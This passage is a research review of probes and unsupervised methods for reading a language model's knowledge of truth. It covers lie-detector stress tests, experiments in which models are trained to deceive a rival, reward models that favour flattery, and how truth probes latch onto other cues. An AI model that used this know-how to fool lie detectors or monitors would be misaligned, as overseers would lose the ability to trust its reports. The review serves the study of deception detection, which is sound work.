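The wording of an answer can also reveal its label. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) fitted a classifier to six simple features of TruthfulQA answers: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with one, the share of hedging words, the number of words, their average length and how varied they are. Without seeing the questions or using a language model, the classifier separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.715. The AUROC fell to 0.592 without the two negation features. It makes sense that negation helps, because TruthfulQA covers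 misconceptions and its correct answers often deny something.

On HaluEval's question-answering data, the same six features scored 0.973. The made-up answers there average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so Cho and colleagues' score of 0.99 on HaluEval may have little to do with truth. On TruthfulQA, they found that length alone was almost useless and that their probe still worked on paraphrased answers, but they didn't address negation. Their TruthfulQA scores are well above the six features' 0.715, so these features can't fully account for them.

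To test whether classifiers rely on such cues, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write pairs of true and false answers to 131 new questions, with the cues reversed. The false answers were longer and contained negations and hedges, while the true ones were short positive statements. The team trained linear classifiers on TruthfulQA, using fixed representations from nine models, and had each classifier pick the true answer from every new pair. Guessing would be right half the time.

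With representations from Llama 3.2 3B, the model that gave Cho and colleagues their best result, the classifier picked the true answer only 26.7% of the time. Namjoo and colleagues then removed the TruthfulQA pairs that most reinforced the cues, leaving 476 of 790, and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy rose to 45.0%, still below chance. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 58.0% with Phi-3.5-mini but hardly changed with Qwen2.5 1.5B, so how much the classifier depended on the cues varied by model.

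Even on another 131 questions, whose answers had no deliberate cues, the nine classifiers were right only 53% to 68% of the time. Removing misleading cues from the fitting data therefore isn't enough to produce a good truth detector. (The two studies also used different ways of extracting a model's representation, so their scores aren't directly comparable.)

### Beliefs of a past era

Another set of conflicts between truth and belief comes from history. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied 15 characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and an unnamed Athenian chronicler. For each character, they collected falsehoods that people of the time believed, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether carries light waves, and falsehoods on similar topics that people of the time would have rejected.

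A probe trained to tell these two groups apart was right 95.2% of the time, so the model's activations carry information about what an era believed. But this probe's direction was almost perpendicular to that of an ordinary truth probe, with a cosine of −0.003 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). The truth probe gave average scores of −1.10 to falsehoods the era believed, −0.97 to falsehoods it rejected, and +0.41 to statements that were accepted then and are still true.

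The scores are stronger evidence than the cosine, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. The scores show that the truth probe didn't classify old beliefs as true. However, people today reject both groups of falsehoods, so a probe for present-day consensus would give the same result.

Sturgeon and colleagues also checked whether playing a character changes the probe scores. Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to be the character raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by 0.86 relative to other falsehoods, though not into the range of true statements. They then rescaled the scores so that the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. On this scale, finetuning the model on the character's answers raised the scores of the false beliefs by only 0.05, while Open Character Training, a more thorough method, raised them by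 0.12.

Finetuning on bad medical advice had a larger effect, even though it wasn't meant to teach a historical worldview. It made the model generally misaligned, and claims that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. It also changed the direction that best separated true from false, and the new direction had a cosine of about 0.58 with the original. A developer who keeps using an old probe after further training may therefore be measuring something slightly different.

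### How context moves the score

A probe's score for a statement also depends on the text before it. This is partly desirable, because a model that has just read "New York is in the northern hemisphere" should be more confident that New York's shortest days come in December. Schouten and colleagues tested this with pairs of premises and conclusions, mainly in Llama 2 and OLMo models. One of their probes, fitted to answers without premises, gave conclusions an average probability of 0.50 with no premise, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one.

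Irrelevant text also changed the scores. Random characters in place of the premise changed that probe's scores about as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated sentence changed them about 90% as much. When the probe was fitted to examples that included premises, both effects fell to between 50% and 60% of the real premise's effect.

Schouten and colleagues then shifted the model's representation of a premise along the supposed truth direction. When they made a premise look less true, the scores of conclusions it supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the scores of conclusions it contradicted rose. The model apparently uses this direction when it draws inferences. But the direction may represent truth given what the text says more than truth itself. In its later layers, an instruction-tuned OLMo model relied more than the original model on what a premise asserted,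 and less on its own evaluation of the premise. This could be a problem for ELK if the text contains someone's mistaken conclusion.

### Setting truth against what the task calls for

The most direct way to find out what a probe measures is to test it where truth conflicts with a suspected alternative. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three such tests:

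- *Likelihood.* The prompt contains example questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model is more likely to answer the next question wrongly.
- *Persona belief.* The model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but nothing tells it to express that belief.
- *Compliance.* The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer ignores the format, "(13)", and the wrong one follows it, "[11]".

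In a fourth test, the model plays someone who rejects basic facts, such as a flat-earther. Two answers to the same question follow each character prompt, one the model gave in character and one it gave as an ordinary assistant. Because both answers follow the same prompt, a probe can't succeed just by recognising the character.

The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The first two probes learned from the same statements about cities and translations, with and without chat formatting. Another learned from the model's replies to the question "Did you lie?".

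| Probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance | Fact-denying characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 | 0.607 |
| Statements in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
| Statements plus forced wrong answers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

Likelihood hardly affected the plain truth probe, but the probe failed badly on compliance. It usually ranked a wrong answer in the right format above a right answer in the wrong format. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the tests.

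Von Klinski and colleagues designed the probe in the last row to avoid these failures. They added questions to its fitting data on which the prompt told the model to answer wrongly. They supplied both possible answers and labelled each as correct or incorrect, so the correct answer was the one that went against the prompt and was less likely. They also added a third topic, the symbols of chemical elements.

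The probe's perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, since its fitting data contained the same conflicts. Its 0.976 on the characters is more impressive, because they were not in that data. But the probe may still track something other than truth that nobody has tested. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the first three tests but scored 0.171 on the characters.

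Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants, and defined a lie as a statement that contradicts the assistant's usual view. On these questions, a probe for what the assistant would normally say would do as well as a probe for truth. The two probes would give different results wherever the assistant has learned to repeat a popular mistake, but the study excluded such questions, so it did not test whether probes follow human error.

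### When truth and the expected answer always match

In Jayabahu's experiment, a model tells an ally a secret bit and gives a rival the opposite value. The experiment shows what can happen when the data used to fit a probe contain no conflicts. The prompt assigns a letter to each value, for example L for 0 and K for 1, and the model answers with a letter. The letters change every time, so a probe can't do well just by predicting a particular one.

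Suppose the activations carry both the true bit T and the prescribed answer A, each coded as +1 or −1, and the probe's score is aT + bA. With an ally, A equals T, so the score is (a + b)T, which ranks the bits perfectly whenever a + b is positive. With a rival, A equals −T, so the score is (a − b)T, which ranks the bits correctly if a is larger than b and in reverse if b is larger.

The conversations with allies don't determine which weight is larger. In conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must sum to 1. Jayabahu reports an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 at the last layer of a Gemma 2 9B model that lied to the rival every time, so the same probe scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer.

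A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation needs a + b and a − b to be positive, so it has to give truth more weight than the prescribed answer. This probe scored 1.000. Reversing the sign of the first probe wouldn't produce the same result, because the reversed probe would be wrong about allies. A linear probe also couldn't get this result from the prescribed answer and the listener's role alone, because the true bit depends on how the two combine.

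A probe trained on ambiguous labels can reverse, but doesn't always. In earlier layers, the probe fitted only to allies also ranked the rivals' bits perfectly. Its score fell sharply in the later layers, perhaps because these prepare the output and so represent the answer more strongly. In two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same value every time, the probe scored 0.815 and 0.969 even in the last layer.

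A researcher can't tell which kind of probe they have from its accuracy on new conversations with allies. Jayabahu instructed Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals, using several wordings of the instruction. On conversations with rivals under one wording, a probe fitted to that wording scored 0.080, while a probe fitted to a different wording scored 0.986. Both probes were right every time with allies.

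The better probe had about twice as many examples as the other, and Jayabahu didn't compare probes with equal amounts of data. The extra examples also gave the true bit for conversations in which the model lied. A developer whose model hasn't yet been caught lying may have no such examples.

Because the prompt stated the bit, the probe may have just read a copy of it. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers. A stated bit was already readable by layer 4. This suggests that the probe was reading the result of a computation. But three attempts to use reward to train a model to deceive reliably in this version failed, so the full contrast has only appeared with stated bits.

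The reward-trained Gemma model also showed little sign of using what the better probe read. When Jayabahu added that probe's direction to the model's activations, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful.

### Questions that people get wrong

The same algebra applies to human error if A is the answer people would give, the allies are questions people get right, and the rivals are yes-or-no questions they get wrong. If every labelled example comes from the questions people get right, the labels for truth and human opinion are identical. On the questions people get wrong, the labels are opposite, so the probe's AUROC for truth is 1 minus its AUROC for human opinion. A probe that scores perfectly on the questions people get right can have any AUROC for truth from 0 to 1 on the questions they get wrong.

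Jayabahu's remedy isn't available here because it requires correct labels for cases where truth and opinion differ. Adding more facts that everyone agrees on wouldn't help either, since truth and opinion have the same labels for those facts.

Researchers can still rule out specific alternatives to truth by finding cases where the two conflict, as they have done with an era's beliefs, a character's opinions and the format of an answer. Experts can also label misconceptions that most people hold. Each of these tests rules out one kind of human simulator, but none rules out a simulator of the experts themselves. Labels from a trusted vault operator have the same limitation.

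Probes could also help people choose which claims to check. If two probes agree on everything people can verify but disagree about a new claim, the labels evidently didn't determine what at least one of them measures, and the claim is worth checking. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since both probes might reproduce the same human mistake. Either way, settling whether the claim is true would take evidence from outside the probes, such as a new experiment.

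A researcher could imitate the problem more closely by fitting a probe only to statements that a scientist in 1840 would have labelled correctly, then testing it on statements the scientist would have got wrong, such as claims about germs or the aether. The labels would be realistic, but the model would not, because it was trained on modern textbooks that give the right answers. A model that had discovered something unknown to people would have had no such text to learn from, and its discovery might be harder to detect with a probe.

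## Training without labels, or only on easy cases

Developers can keep people's mistakes out of the training data by using no labels, or only labels for questions that people answer reliably. But many rules still fit the data, and which one a model or probe learns depends largely on which features are most salient in the pretrained model.

### A probe fitted by consistency alone

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which the Claude agents used to raise PGR, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues designed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) to read the answers to yes-or-no questions from a model's activations without labels. They write out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the activations for both.

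One version is true and the other false, but the two also end in different words. To remove the effect of the final word, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of this loss over all the questions:

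L = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The first term rewards consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always answered 0.5 would achieve that, so the second term rewards confidence. It is the square of the smaller probability, so it is zero only when the probe assigns probability 0 to at least one answer.

| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
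|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so CCS can't distinguish truth from its exact reverse. In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever sign gave the higher accuracy, which uses a little information from the correct answers. They also describe a way to find the sign without labels in principle, using statements joined by "and".

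CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets, which covered subjects such as film reviews, news topics and common sense. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options were equally common, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes fitted with correct labels were right 83.7% of the time. These averages leave out a sixth model, which had trained on most of the datasets.

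CCS also stayed accurate when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. These lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A direct translator should behave this way, but the model may not have been imitating the wrong answers. Burns and colleagues saw similar behaviour when the prompt began with correctly answered questions, so an unusual prompt may have been enough to confuse the model.

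A simpler method, which doesn't use the consistency loss, did almost as well as CCS, averaging 70.1% accuracy. It subtracts the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation for each question, then finds the direction in which these differences vary most (their first principal component). Burns and colleagues saw this result as evidence that truth is a salient feature. The result also suggests that CCS works mainly because of that salience, not because of the logical consistency its loss enforces.

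### Other features are consistent too

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions instead of the truth. For example, let h be 1 if a question has an odd number of words and 0 otherwise, and consider a probe that gives p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too.

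The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They ended each film-review prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS and two other methods that don't use labels did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the CCS probes identified the added word every time.

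In a more realistic test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review, which was chosen at random. The methods without labels learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Probes fitted with correct labels still worked, so the model did represent the right answer. An instruction-tuned model showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

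The probes may not have represented Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the answer at the end of the prompt repeated the word in Alice's verdict. They avoid this shortcut in another experiment, where the prompt showed Alice identifying the topics of several texts. She was right except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt then gave a new text without her answer. When that text was about a company, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights. The other methods without labels mostly remained accurate.

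Researchers could require more kinds of consistency than CCS does, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem. Representing what other people believe helps a capable model predict what they write, and those beliefs can follow the same logical rules as the model's own knowledge. Collin Burns had suggested that a model might have only a few features that look like truth, so people could examine each one to find which represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many, including features that represent the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people.

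The same argument applies to a human simulator. Checking for consistency can expose one that simulates people who contradict themselves, as people often do, but not one that simulates a careful expert whose wrong beliefs are consistent with each other.

### Labels that predict one another

The study in which models beat people at guessing which blog post a man wrote also introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). In this method, a pretrained model labels a dataset and then trains on its own labels. Wen and colleagues search for labels that are mutually predictable, meaning that the model could guess each one from all the others. They give a set of labels the score

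U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I

Here yᵢ is the label for example xᵢ, P is the probability the model gives to that label, and α is a weight. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both labelled correct. Without this penalty, the search could end up giving every example the same label, because identical labels would be very easy to predict.

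There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and some that lower it, but fewer of the latter as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues compared models finetuned on ICM's labels with models finetuned on correct labels or on labels from GPT-4o. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

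| Task | ICM's labels | Correct labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Guessing which blogger is a man | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

CCS did much worse, scoring 67% on maths and 63% on misconceptions. Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability helps with the problem Farquhar and colleagues identified, because a feature has to do more than satisfy a simple logical rule. But labels that marked every popular belief as true could also predict one another well.

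The TruthfulQA result is therefore the most relevant to ELK, since people often get these questions wrong. It suggests that truth was more salient to the model than popular belief. However, some information about the correct answers leaked into the method. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that ICM's consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the correct labels to decide which answers to a question should be labelled alike. If the model recognised one answer as obviously false, the rule could give the model the right labels for the others. Wen and colleagues found that removing the rule made the results only moderately worse, so the leak probably doesn't explain most of the success. The model may also have seen TruthfulQA and its answers in pretraining.

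ICM fails when the desired feature isn't salient to the model. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then used ICM to label which of two poems was better. Its labels were no more accurate than guessing. This is an extreme case, because nothing told the model about the preference.

In another test, models prompted with ICM's labels did substantially better than models prompted with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. In the GPT-4 experiments, by contrast, random errors harmed students less than a real supervisor's errors did. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels work better because they fit the model's understanding of the task. This also means the method is likely to reinforce the model's misconceptions. That is a smaller problem for ELK than for accuracy, since the goal of ELK is only to elicit what the model knows.

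Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. Another Claude model's reward model graded the answers, so these scores don't directly measure truth. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an earlier account of the work, reported that an assistant based on the smaller Haiku 3.5 outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

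ICM's search may not be necessary for results like those in the table. Shrivastava and colleagues found that showing a model four examples with random labels raised its accuracy by about 10 points on maths and 13 on TruthfulQA. Finetuning a model on its own initial answers, after removing contradictions, worked almost as well as finetuning on correct labels for maths and for choosing the better chat reply, but not for TruthfulQA.

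These comparisons used fewer than 3,000 training examples. With more than ten times as many, correct labels raised accuracy by about another 10 points, while most of the simple methods either didn't improve or fell nearly to chance. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at that size. If a method does as well as correct labels on a small dataset, that may therefore show only that a little training is enough to make a model attempt the task properly.

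*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats coherence as a form of regularisation that favours sets of answers that are jointly likely under the pretrained model. This improves accuracy when the pretrained model approximates the process that produces the right answers well. That is plausible for school mathematics, which people usually write about correctly, but less so for topics where most of what people write is wrong.

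### From easy questions to hard ones

With easy-to-hard generalization, developers use labels but only for questions that people can answer correctly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reported an early success. They measured how well a model did on hard questions after learning from easy examples, from hard examples or from none:

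Supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) ÷ (hard − none)

This resembles PGR, but the floor is the same model's score without any examples, not a weaker supervisor's score. If a model got 50% of the hard questions right with no examples, 58% with easy examples and 60% with hard ones, the easy examples would have recovered 80% of the gap.

Hase and colleagues used school and college science questions, general-knowledge trivia and maths word problems. They defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade, experts' ratings and number of reasoning steps. Llama 2 70B, with eight or ten examples in its prompt, usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. High-school examples worked as well as college examples for college science questions.

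They suggest that the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, perhaps by leading it to answer from a general representation of truth. The examples seem to have done more than show the model the format, because trivially simple questions in the same format gave different results.

Training on easy examples can even work better than training on hard ones if the easy labels are more reliable, as in one test where 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. But the benefit fell as the difference in difficulty between the training and test questions grew. On college science questions, the model recovered 74% of the gap with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

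Hase and colleagues could grade the hard questions because people already knew the answers. A model that had learned to answer as a well-informed person would therefore have done as well as one that had learned to report the truth. The result shows that labels on easy questions can bring out ability on harder ones, but not which of these two rules the model learned. The models may also have memorised some of the answers in pretraining.

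In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found much less transfer. They estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models, then divided each of six datasets into ten groups from easiest to hardest. They finetuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the rest. Models improved most on groups close in difficulty to the one they were trained on. On groups much easier or harder than that, they sometimes did worse than before finetuning.

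The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Kordi and colleagues found that how difficult people find a question has little to do with how difficult models find it. A set of questions that people find easy can therefore include many that models find hard, which may explain why training on it transfers so well. Difficulty for people matters more to ELK, because it determines which labels developers can obtain. All the models in Kordi and colleagues' study had also already been instruction-tuned, which may have left less knowledge to bring out.

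Results from teaching models to solve maths problems are also mixed:

- *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning at five levels of difficulty. Those trained on easier problems failed to generalise to harder ones.
- *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) found the opposite for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On problems at the second-highest of five levels, it scored 29.0% after training on the three easiest levels and 24.9% after training on all five.
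- *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained students on feedback from a teacher model. Grade-school problems and very hard problems led to average scores within two points of each other.

These studies are less relevant to ELK because they partly measure how well a model learns a new skill, whereas ELK assumes the model already knows the answer.

Probes can also generalise from easy cases, as Mallen and colleagues found with the quirky models. Bao and colleagues fitted probes to simple factual statements and found that they generalised to exam questions and trivia. In both studies, however, the main competing features were few or fairly weak.

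### When another feature is more salient than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that standard benchmarks make these methods look better than they are. The benchmarks usually have no feature more salient than truth, equal numbers of true and false examples, and only questions with definite answers. The team built datasets that lacked each of these advantages.

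They gave every method a pretrained Llama 3.1 model and unlabelled examples of a hard task. Some methods also used labelled examples of an easy task, namely statements that one number is larger than another. The main methods were:

- *Bootstrapped prompting.* The model labels some examples, and these labels go into its prompt when it labels the next batch. Canavan and colleagues used this in place of ICM because it is much cheaper and gives labels of similar accuracy.
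- *Probes without labels.* These used CCS or the first principal component.
- *An easy-to-hard probe.* This learned only from the labelled comparisons of numbers.

For comparison, the team also tested probes and prompts with correct labels for the hard task.

In the first dataset, the model saw two solutions to a maths problem and had to identify the correct one. The prompt also included an answer attributed to a professor, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Including this answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. When Canavan and colleagues instead added punctuation to one solution, most methods lost less than 5 points, and when they changed its tense, most lost less than 2.

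The professor's answer was probably the most salient of these features. It is also the closest to the ELK problem, because it is another person's conclusion about the question. The answer was random, so a method that followed it would have 50% accuracy. The methods had no flawed labels to copy, but an opinion in the prompt still made many of them less accurate.

The team tested a more natural conflict with LIAR, a collection of political statements rated by fact-checkers. Each statement was also labeled by political leaning, which was unrelated to its truth. Every method's answers matched political leaning better than factual correctness when the question was whether a statement was left-wing, as they should. But nearly all the methods still followed political leaning when the question was whether the statement was factually correct.

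Part of the reason may be that Llama 3.1 8B, the model used here, barely represents whether many of these claims are true, so truth can't be a very salient feature. But a developer using these methods would face the same uncertainty, and the answers would look like judgements of fact.

A test on online comments gave a similar result. Some comments were toxic and some were sexually explicit, and the prompt was about one or the other. Even when it was about sexual explicitness, most methods' predictions matched toxicity at least as closely. So the problem isn't specific to truth. Without labels for the task, these methods tend to pick out the most salient distinction in the data, and a clear instruction often isn't enough to change that.

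### Unbalanced data and questions with no right answer

A developer without labels can't make sure that half the examples are true. Someone looking for rare failures, for example, would mostly have examples in which nothing went wrong.

This could be a serious problem for CCS, which subtracts the average activation for each version of the prompt to remove the effect of the final word. If every maths solution in the training set is wrong, the version that calls a solution correct is always false, and the version that calls it incorrect is always true. Truth then varies with the final word, so subtracting the averages should remove truth as well.

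Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions from 0% to 100%. When all the solutions were correct, CCS and the principal-component probe did much worse than with balanced data, as expected. But when all the solutions were wrong, they did about as well as with balanced data or better, which surprised the researchers. The solutions may still have provided some information about truth because the model represented some as more clearly wrong than others, though that wouldn't explain why the two extremes gave different results. The easy-to-hard probe was unaffected because it didn't use these examples.

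The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. The opinions had no objectively correct answer, so a good method would score them near the middle, with correct maths solutions well above and incorrect ones well below. The team measured this with a quantity called relative confidence:

R = ½Var(M) ÷ [½Var(M) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_M − μ_P)²]

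M is the set of scores for the maths solutions, and P is the set for the political claims. Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and μ is the average score. If both sets of scores have the same distribution, R is 50%. If the averages are equal but the maths scores have twice the standard deviation, their variance is four times as large and R is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%. If every political claim gets the average maths score, R is 100%.

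No method without correct labels for the task reached an R of 60%, even though some ranked the maths solutions well (AUROC above 0.8). If the average scores were equal, an R of 60% would mean that the maths scores spread only about 22% more widely than the political ones. The methods were therefore almost as confident about matters of opinion as about arithmetic, or more confident.

CCS learned to separate maths from politics, which was easier than separating true answers from false ones. Bootstrapped prompting labelled all the liberal answers as correct, according to Canavan and colleagues' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). Labels that always favour one side are highly predictable, so this method can make a model's political lean look like fact. The mixture of topics is artificial, as they acknowledge, but a real dataset could easily contain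 questions the model can't answer.

### Combining methods

Easy labels might help an unsupervised method find the right feature. Canavan and colleagues fitted a probe to minimise both the CCS loss on the hard examples and the errors on the easy ones. They hoped the hard examples would reveal which features were salient and the easy labels would rule out the irrelevant ones.

They also combined 128 or 256 probes into an ensemble, in case truth was salient but not the most salient feature. The probes were either random directions or successive principal components. In some ensembles, they reversed any probe that disagreed with the majority of the others' answers, so that the probes' answers wouldn't cancel out. In others, they gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy examples.

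None of these methods did well in all the tests. On the political statements, only ensembles of principal components followed factual correctness more than political leaning. They did less well on the online comments, where only bootstrapped prompting had similar success.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed reducing the effect of a distracting feature by sorting the activations into clusters and subtracting each cluster's average from the activations in it. Canavan and colleagues tried this remedy with the professor's answer and found no appreciable improvement. They didn't test methods that finetune the model, so the results don't show how a finetuned student would have done.

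Easy labels also can't rule out every distracting feature. They can rule out political leaning, because a person's politics doesn't affect whether 7 is larger than 5. But everyone agrees on the easy cases, so labels for them can't separate truth from human opinion.

### Failures that nobody would notice

Canavan and colleagues could see all these failures because they had the correct answers. Developers would most want to use such methods when they don't have the correct answers, and then they might not notice that a method had found the wrong feature. Its answers could still be confident and consistent with one another, since several of these methods select for confidence and consistency. The researchers give the example of a method for detecting when AI systems break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. It might do well on ordinary benchmarks but miss the real cases, and no one might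 question it until something went badly wrong.

When Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM by running its published code on pairs of chat replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. They confirmed with Wen and colleagues that they were using the original settings. Stopping at the peak would have required correct labels, as it would have for the students in the GPT-4 experiments.

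Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets that include the difficulties developers expect in real use. If a method follows a professor's random answer in a maths test, developers have little reason to trust it where experts may be wrong. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because researchers can test only for distractions they have thought of, and Canavan and colleagues warn that real tasks may contain others.

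## Reward models trained on human comparisons, and the policies trained against them

Developers of chat assistants usually do have labels, in the form of people's choices between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to these choices and then train the assistant, called the policy, against that model.

In the GPT-4 experiments, students recovered only about 10% of the performance gap on ChatGPT's reward data, but people's choices were treated as the ground truth. If those choices are sometimes wrong, the reward model may copy the errors, drop them or exaggerate them. The policy is then trained against that reward model, with any errors it has learned.

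### How a shared bias becomes a score

Most reward models, including those in the GPT-4 experiments, link scores to choices through the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose a proportion p of people prefer A. If the model fits this pair exactly, the difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds:

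r_A − r_B = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

An even split gives a difference of 0, and a 70% preference for A gives 0.85. The formula has no term for whether A is correct, so correctness affects the score only by affecting people's choices.

Random slips shrink the better answer's lead in score but don't erase it if they affect fewer than half of the choices. Suppose 80% of people prefer the better answer, but one choice in ten is a slip that records the opposite of what the rater meant. The better answer then gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the choices, and its lead falls from 1.39 to 1.05. A bias that most raters share can reverse the lead, because it always pushes in the same direction. If 52% of people would normally prefer the better answer and a shared bias lowers that to 49%, the better answer gets the lower score.

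Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, follow one possible bias of this kind from the rater to the policy. They suggest that people who work for long periods under stress, or with distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fraction f of the choices come from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall probability rises by fδ. With a fifth of the choices affected and a δ of 0.15, an even split moves from 0.50 to 0.53. The score difference moves from 0 to

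ln(0.53 ÷ 0.47) ≈ 0.12

Hiring more raters doesn't remove this shift if the new raters work under the same conditions. Extra raters also reduce chance errors less than the same number of independent raters would. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue for this mechanism but don't measure it. Their numbers are illustrative, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, not from people who compare chat replies. But the arithmetic holds for any shared bias, whatever its cause.

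### Cues that reward models exaggerate

A reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it must learn which features of an answer people tend to like. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested how well reward models weigh five such features:

- *Length:* the answer uses more words without adding much information.
- *Structure:* it is a list instead of ordinary prose.
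- *Jargon:* it uses technical terms that the question doesn't call for.
- *Sycophancy:* it agrees with or flatters the user excessively.
- *Vagueness:* it makes many general claims instead of a few specific ones.

To isolate each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so side effects of rewriting should mostly cancel out. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The team then scored the same pairs with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons.

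The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for structure, because people liked lists too. Averaged over the five features, the correlation with preference was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

The training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time.

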